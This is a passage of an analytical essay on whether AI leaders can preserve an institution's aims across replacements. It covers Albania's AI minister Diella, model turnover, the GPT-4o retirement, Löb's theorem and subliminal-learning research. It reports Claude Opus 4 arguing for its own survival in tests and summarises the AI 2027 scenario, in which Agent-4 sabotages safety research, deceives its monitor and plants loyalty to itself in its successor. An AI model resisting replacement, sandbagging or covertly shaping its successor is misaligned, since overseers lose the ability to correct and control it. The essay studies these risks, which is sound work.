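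The court held that the disputed passages concern one person, the prime minister whom the decrees appointed, and create no new powers or state structures by themselves, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). On that reading, Diella's title depends on Rama's appointment. The next prime minister will take office under a new decree, and if it does not mention Diella, nobody will have a duty to run a virtual minister. The Ben & Jerry's merger agreement similarly tied a right to sue to two named men.

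### The agency that runs Diella

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and writes the scripts that guide Diella's answers. Tirana Times describes AKSHI as an office under the prime minister's authority. In December 2025 prosecutors placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. According to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*, prosecutors suspect a criminal group of rigging the agency's tenders, partly through violence and hostage-taking.

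The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, examined the case in the summer of 2026. By then the authorities had ordered more than 40 million euros in assets seized, but no court had convicted any of the accused. OCCRP found that the contracts for developing Diella were not among the suspect tenders.

There is no evidence that anyone corrupted Diella, but the accused officials ran the agency that controlled it. According to Alfapress, the *New York Times* asked whether somebody could program an AI minister to overlook signs of corruption or feed it false data. Dr Hoxhaj, an academic the newspaper interviewed, answered that only time would tell, and credited the government with not interfering in the investigation. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government, told OCCRP that even the most advanced system depends on the people who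 build it, supply its data and check its results.

If such a change happened, outsiders might not notice. Joseph Tkach had to preach for three hours to change his church's teaching, and ministers who disagreed could leave and found their own churches. An agency can rewrite an AI's instructions in an afternoon, and the AI will appear the next day with the same name, face and voice. A regime can survive this way while its aims change unnoticed, without even a new ruler to make people suspicious.

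After a year in the post, Diella had no ministry, staff or budget, and its part in awarding contracts was still unclear, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Rama has said it will eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, according to *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026). In November 2026 the government released a video in which Diella presented a plan to centralise procurement. In the speech, quoted in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella said that the prime minister had asked it to be there. The figures it gave, including about 20,000 interactions a day, describe its old job of helping people with the portal. The system was on version 2.0 when Rama made it a minister and is now on version 4.0.

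### Whose successions count

Several groups of people can change or remove each of these AI managers.

| What they control | Project Vend | Diella |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic | OpenAI, which supplies its models through Microsoft |
| The instructions and tools | Anthropic and Andon Labs | AKSHI |
| The post | Anthropic | The prime minister, under the president's decrees |
| The human who answers for mistakes | The project's overseers | The official who has the legal power |

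Each of these groups has its own successions. A new board at OpenAI could withdraw a model, a new director of AKSHI could rewrite Diella's scripts, and a new Albanian government could drop Diella's title. Diella doesn't age, but it is unlikely to remain a minister after the politicians who want it in the role leave office.

In the earlier invented example, where most of the risk came from handovers, an institution's founding aims lasted about 36 years on average. If the institution puts an AI in charge, the AI needs no successor. But if a human government can still alter the AI and keeps changing hands as before, the government's handovers threaten the aims at the old rate, and the average stays at 36 years. If a foreign supplier also controls the weights, and its changes of leadership are just as dangerous, the yearly risk rises from 2.78 to about 4.6 percent and the average falls to 22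 years.

The second figure is probably too pessimistic. An institution can change suppliers or run a model from weights it has stored itself. Officials might also hesitate to alter an AI that the public trusts, as Ottoman rulers long hesitated to seize waqfs. But the first figure applies to any AI leader that humans can overrule, however faithful the AI is.

The problems of succession could also return among the people who control the AI. Ministers who expect a change of prime minister have reason to ask what the next one will do with the system, and to get close to whoever has access to it. The stakes may even be higher than before, because the winner might take control of an AI administration just by changing its instructions, while Stalin's heirs needed years to put their own people into the party's provincial offices.

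Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this by giving the AI, and other AIs loyal to it, the force to defend the institution against everyone, including its own officials. Founders unwilling to go that far could divide control instead. Marta Veld's Harbour Council, for example, could encrypt the weights and instructions of its AI harbourmaster and split the key among its nine members, so that any change needed five members' consent. One corrupt member could do little alone. But members would still retire and die, and the charter lets the others choose their replacements, so the harbourmaster would keep its instructions only until five members wanted to change them.

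## When the AI leader is replaced by a newer model

An exact copy of an AI leader has the same abilities as well as the same aims, so it falls behind as developers release better models, which they do several times a year. Kings never had this problem, because an heir was a human being much like his father, and nobody deposed a healthy king because a more capable kind of human had appeared.

Suppose Marta Veld's Harbour Council stores its AI harbourmaster's weights and never changes them. A few years later a nearby port buys a newer model that turns ships around in half the time, and shipping lines start going there instead. The council could keep its harbourmaster and lose the trade. It could train the old harbourmaster further, which would alter the weights and perhaps the aims. Or it could install a successor model, a newly trained AI that takes over the older one's work, and hope that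 it is as firm about never selling the docks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this choice by giving their institution no rivals, so it can be slow without losing out to one. An ordinary port, company or country has rivals and would face the choice repeatedly.

### How often a better model arrives

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ranks language models on an index built from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest lasted 98 days.

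Some of these changes were trivial. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, from the same company, which scored 150.5. The margin of error on each score is several points. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Models also stay in use after more capable ones are released. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT.

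Even 451 days is short beside a human reign. In the earlier invented example, an institution changed its leader every 20 years, and each change had a 30 percent chance of ending its founding aims. An institution that replaced its AI every 451 days would go through about 16 replacements in 20 years. For all of them together to be no more dangerous than one human succession, each could have at most this chance of ending the aims:

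1 − 0.7^(1/16.2) ≈ 0.022

So each replacement would have to be about fourteen times safer than a change of human leader to break even. If the institution switched to the best model every seven weeks, the limit on the risk of each replacement would be about 0.24 percent.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested, and within days chief executive Sam Altman promised to keep GPT-4o for paying customers and to watch how many people used it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model on 13 February, since only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand because only paying customers could choose it.

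Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, sorted them by topic and by the reasons people gave. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equal substitute (a post could count towards two reasons). Only about 2 percent of all readable posts were mainly about finding an alternative. Wu concludes that people were disputing whether anything could replace the model rather than asking for help switching.

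These were the most committed users, since anyone content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which wrote about ten each. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27 percent and of dependence on the old model for work in about 13 percent. In many of the posts, the main complaint was losing the choice of model.

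OpenAI kept some of what these users valued. It says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered settings for warmth and a "Friendly" style. But it had deliberately removed some of what they missed, much as Joseph Tkach knew which of Armstrong's doctrines he was dropping. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, and it later listed a fall in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. GPT-5.1 then left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, after less than four months.

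From September 2025, ChatGPT could also pass a conversation to another model partway through when the subject became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. Attentive users noticed a change of tone, but an institution that identified its AI by the name on the screen might not notice that a different model had answered.

GPT-4o was also never a single model. OpenAI updated it repeatedly and gave software developers dated versions that stayed fixed. According to Wu, the latest of these dates from November 2024, and OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users had grown used to. The founders of an AI-run institution would have to choose which version of their leader to store, but with GPT-4o, OpenAI made that choice for its customers.

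OpenAI will shut down developers' access to the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 and recommends moving to GPT-6 Luna. It normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models, and some customers may be able to pay for longer access. Any version that a customer has trained further shuts down along with the original. If the Harbour Council had trained such a version on Veld's charter, the council would lose that training when its supplier retired the original model.

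*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people using the versions of GPT-4o still open to developers to train a substitute at home. They could not copy the weights, which OpenAI does not release, so they trained another model on GPT-4o's output. How much of the original model this method preserves matters to any institution that has to replace its AI.

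### Keeping the old model in storage

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Before retiring a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use and record any preferences about future models, though it does not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more help for users who had grown attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

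Storing a model's weights is cheap, but running the model for the public is expensive, and that cost rises roughly in line with the number of models on offer. Anthropic therefore retires old models to free capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users. It also gave the model a newsletter after the model said in an interview that it wanted to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic's staff check each essay before posting it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no similar promise for other models.

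An institution that kept the old weights could bring its former leader back unchanged if the successor proved disloyal, which no monarchy could do with a dead king. But someone would have to notice the disloyalty and have the power to act on it. Any promise to preserve the weights also depends on the company that made it, as Franklin's loan funds depended on the courts of Massachusetts.

Anthropic gives the models' own behaviour as one reason for these promises. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival when it faced replacement, especially if the new model would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the testers left it no other option, it acted in ways that Anthropic calls misaligned. The outgoing model, like a ruler, had cause to fear its heir, which is one half of the crown-prince problem.

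Founders might at first welcome an AI that resists replacement. An AI loyal to their aims should object to a successor that would abandon those aims, just as Henry VIII would have objected to Mary. But if the AI they installed has a fault, its resistance also protects the fault. An AI that accepts every replacement is safer if the founders made a mistake, but it will also let whoever controls the institution a century later replace it.

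### Trying to prove that a successor is safe

An institution that wanted to keep its aims for a thousand years, and replaced its AI every 451 days, would go through about 810 replacements. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping its aims through all of them, it would need the risk of failure at each replacement to be no more than about 1 in 7,700. Experience cannot show that a handover is that safe, because people would have to watch about 23,000 replacements without a failure to be 95 percent sure of it, so some researchers have looked for a proof.

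*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the building of very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve others like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, one agent would trust the next if it could prove that the next one's conclusions would be true.

Their difficulty came from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a system of axioms *T* that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □*φ* for "*T* can prove *φ*". Löb's theorem is:

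if *T* proves (□*φ* → *φ*), then *T* proves *φ*

We would like a reasoner to be able to prove, for any statement, "if I can prove this, it is true". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for statements it can already prove.

The theorem follows in a few steps from Kurt Gödel's discovery that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, meaning its freedom from contradictions, unless it is in fact inconsistent:

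1. Suppose *T* proves that if *φ* is provable, then *φ* is true.
2. Add to *T* the assumption that *φ* is false. The enlarged system can now prove that *T* has no proof of *φ*, since a proof would make *φ* true.
3. If *T* has no proof of *φ*, then adding "*φ* is false" to *T* causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent. If assuming that *φ* is false leads to a contradiction, *T* proves *φ*.

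Now suppose that the council's harbourmaster signs a lease only after proving from *T* that the lease leaves the docks in the dockworkers' hands. It is considering a faster successor that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. Let *φ* be the statement "if the successor signs lease 412, the docks stay in the dockworkers' hands". The old harbourmaster knows that the successor will sign only if *T* proves *φ*. To approve the successor, it has to infer *φ* from "*T* proves *φ*", and by Löb's theorem it can do this only if it can already prove *φ*. It would therefore have to check lease 412 in advance, along with every other lease the successor might sign, which would leave little need for a successor.

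This failure does not come from a flaw in the successor, which reasons exactly as its maker does. Limiting both agents' memory and time does not by itself remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources.

One solution is to give the first agent stronger axioms, including the statement that everything *T* proves is true. It can then trust a successor that uses *T*. But that successor can trust only an agent with weaker axioms than its own, so every AI leader would have to reason from weaker assumptions than the one before. Founders could start 810 levels up, which would provide enough levels for a thousand years.

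The harbourmaster does better if it gives up certainty. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that whatever its successor proves is true, but the harbourmaster can still be 99 percent confident of this. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason by probability, though he did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results on keeping properties in this way. Their agents choose whatever has the best expected outcome and follow versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent sticks to the plan it would have chosen before it learned its circumstances.

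Some doubt remains at each handover. If every harbourmaster is rightly 99 percent confident in the next, the chance that all 16 replacements in twenty years go well is about 85 percent. These results also do not apply to today's language models, which do not act on proofs. Nobody knows how to write "this model will keep the docks for the dockworkers" as a statement about a list of weights, so nobody can prove it. Developers instead test how a new model behaves, and the tests may miss some of what it takes from an older model.

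### Traits that pass through numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This is called distillation. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Teachers with broadly harmful tendencies also passed them on through data that looked harmless. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same trained weights.

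A model with only two weights can illustrate how this might happen. Both weights start at 0, and the second controls how much the model likes owls. Making the teacher fond of owls moves both weights to 1. The numbers the model writes depend on the first weight plus a tenth of the second, so the teacher's output shifts by 1.1. Training the student on the teacher's numbers changes each of the student's weights in proportion to its influence on the error. If the training step is 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 1.1 × 1 = 0.55 and the second by 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.055. The student now likes owls slightly, though it trained only on numbers. In a model that started from different weights, the second weight might have controlled something else, and the same numbers would have pushed the model in an unrelated direction.

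Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind, which holds under certain conditions when a student model has the same starting point as its teacher. But according to Nature Asia's account of the peer-reviewed version, they consider the mechanism unclear and tested only simple traits, such as a favourite animal or tree. An institution's founding aims are more complicated than these traits.

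Later studies disagree about how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it is a by-product of LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Outsiders cannot easily check this for OpenAI's models, in which the effect is reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service adapts them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports almost the opposite of the original restriction, with traits passing between models that had different starting weights, training texts, sizes and designs. None of these models had been trained as chat assistants. In some of the experiments, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. This may explain part of the disagreement, because those probabilities carry much more information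 than finished text.

Before choosing its AI's successor, an institution would want to know whether hidden traits pass only between models with a common base. If they do, a wholly new model will not pick up the old leader's faults or loyalties in this way. If they pass more widely, the old leader can influence any successor whose training data it helps to write, and nobody will find the influence by reading the data.

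The successor may also inherit something slightly different from the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training can make a student favour related traits as well as the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait alone can miss the change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier experiments used teachers that liked the subject in question, so they could not show whether students had learned to like the subject or only to focus on it. This matters for the Harbour Council because a harbourmaster preoccupied with the sale of the docks could be for or against it.

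The closest parallel to a line of AI rulers is in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which trained a chain of models, each on the output of the last. When a trait reached the first student model at all, it faded slowly down the chain but remained present. This is reassuring for a founder who expects two or three successions, but not for one who expects hundreds. If each model hypothetically kept 95 percent of a trait from the one before, 44 percent would be left after 16 replacements.

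### When the old AI trains the new one

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work by Cloud and colleagues, notes that developers increasingly use models to generate the data for training better ones. AI systems also do a growing share of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure covers work done under human supervision. People at Anthropic still decide what they want the next Claude to be like, but an AI that does much of the work on its successor can influence it in ways that its supervisors do not check.

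*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes how this could go badly. An American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to help build and supervise the next. Agent-3 tries, more or less sincerely, to make Agent-4 follow the Spec, the company's written rules for its AIs. Agent-3 fails for the same reasons as the human staff. Training rewards Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at hard tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, training cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed at its tasks, advance AI research and avoid being shut down, and it regards the rest of the Spec as a nuisance.

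OpenBrain then assigns Agent-4 to design Agent-5. Individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being switched off, which happens all the time, but the group acts to preserve itself, as human organisations do. The copies hold back on research that might expose them or lead to a replacement they do not control. They plan to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 while it appears loyal to the Spec.

Agent-3, whose job is to test Agent-4, finds signs of this. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage it. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception unusually often. The evidence is not conclusive. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain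 races on and one in which it slows down.

The scenario is a guess, and its forecasters say they are not very attached to it. In July 2025 they pushed back their central estimate for its first big milestone, an AI that codes better than any human, by a year and a half. The copying argument doesn't require an AI as capable as Agent-4, which is also better at AI research than any human. To influence its successor, an AI needs only a part in the training and supervisors who don't check everything it produces, as Khrushchev needed only a post from which he could choose provincial officials.

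In human successions, a ruler usually chose among people who already had their own aims. Khomeini could dismiss Montazeri but could not make him agree with the executions. Agent-4 can decide what its heir will want, and the people meant to approve the heir depend on Agent-4 for what they know about the heir.

Keeping the older model as a judge would help only up to a point. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, but Agent-3 has as much trouble following Agent-4's internal reasoning as humans have following Agent-3's, and Agent-4 knows how to look good to its monitor. If an institution stored its founding AI to check every later one, the founding AI would understand each new generation less well.

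Companies may release models often and in small steps, which would be consistent with Epoch AI's record of frequent and sometimes tiny changes in the lead. Each model would then resemble the last, which could make it easier for the last to check. But if a step one-tenth the size carries one-tenth of the risk, ten of them are about as dangerous as one large step. Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if an older model can catch faults in a slightly newer one that it would miss in a much newer one, and if somebody is willing to wait for that check before installing the next model.
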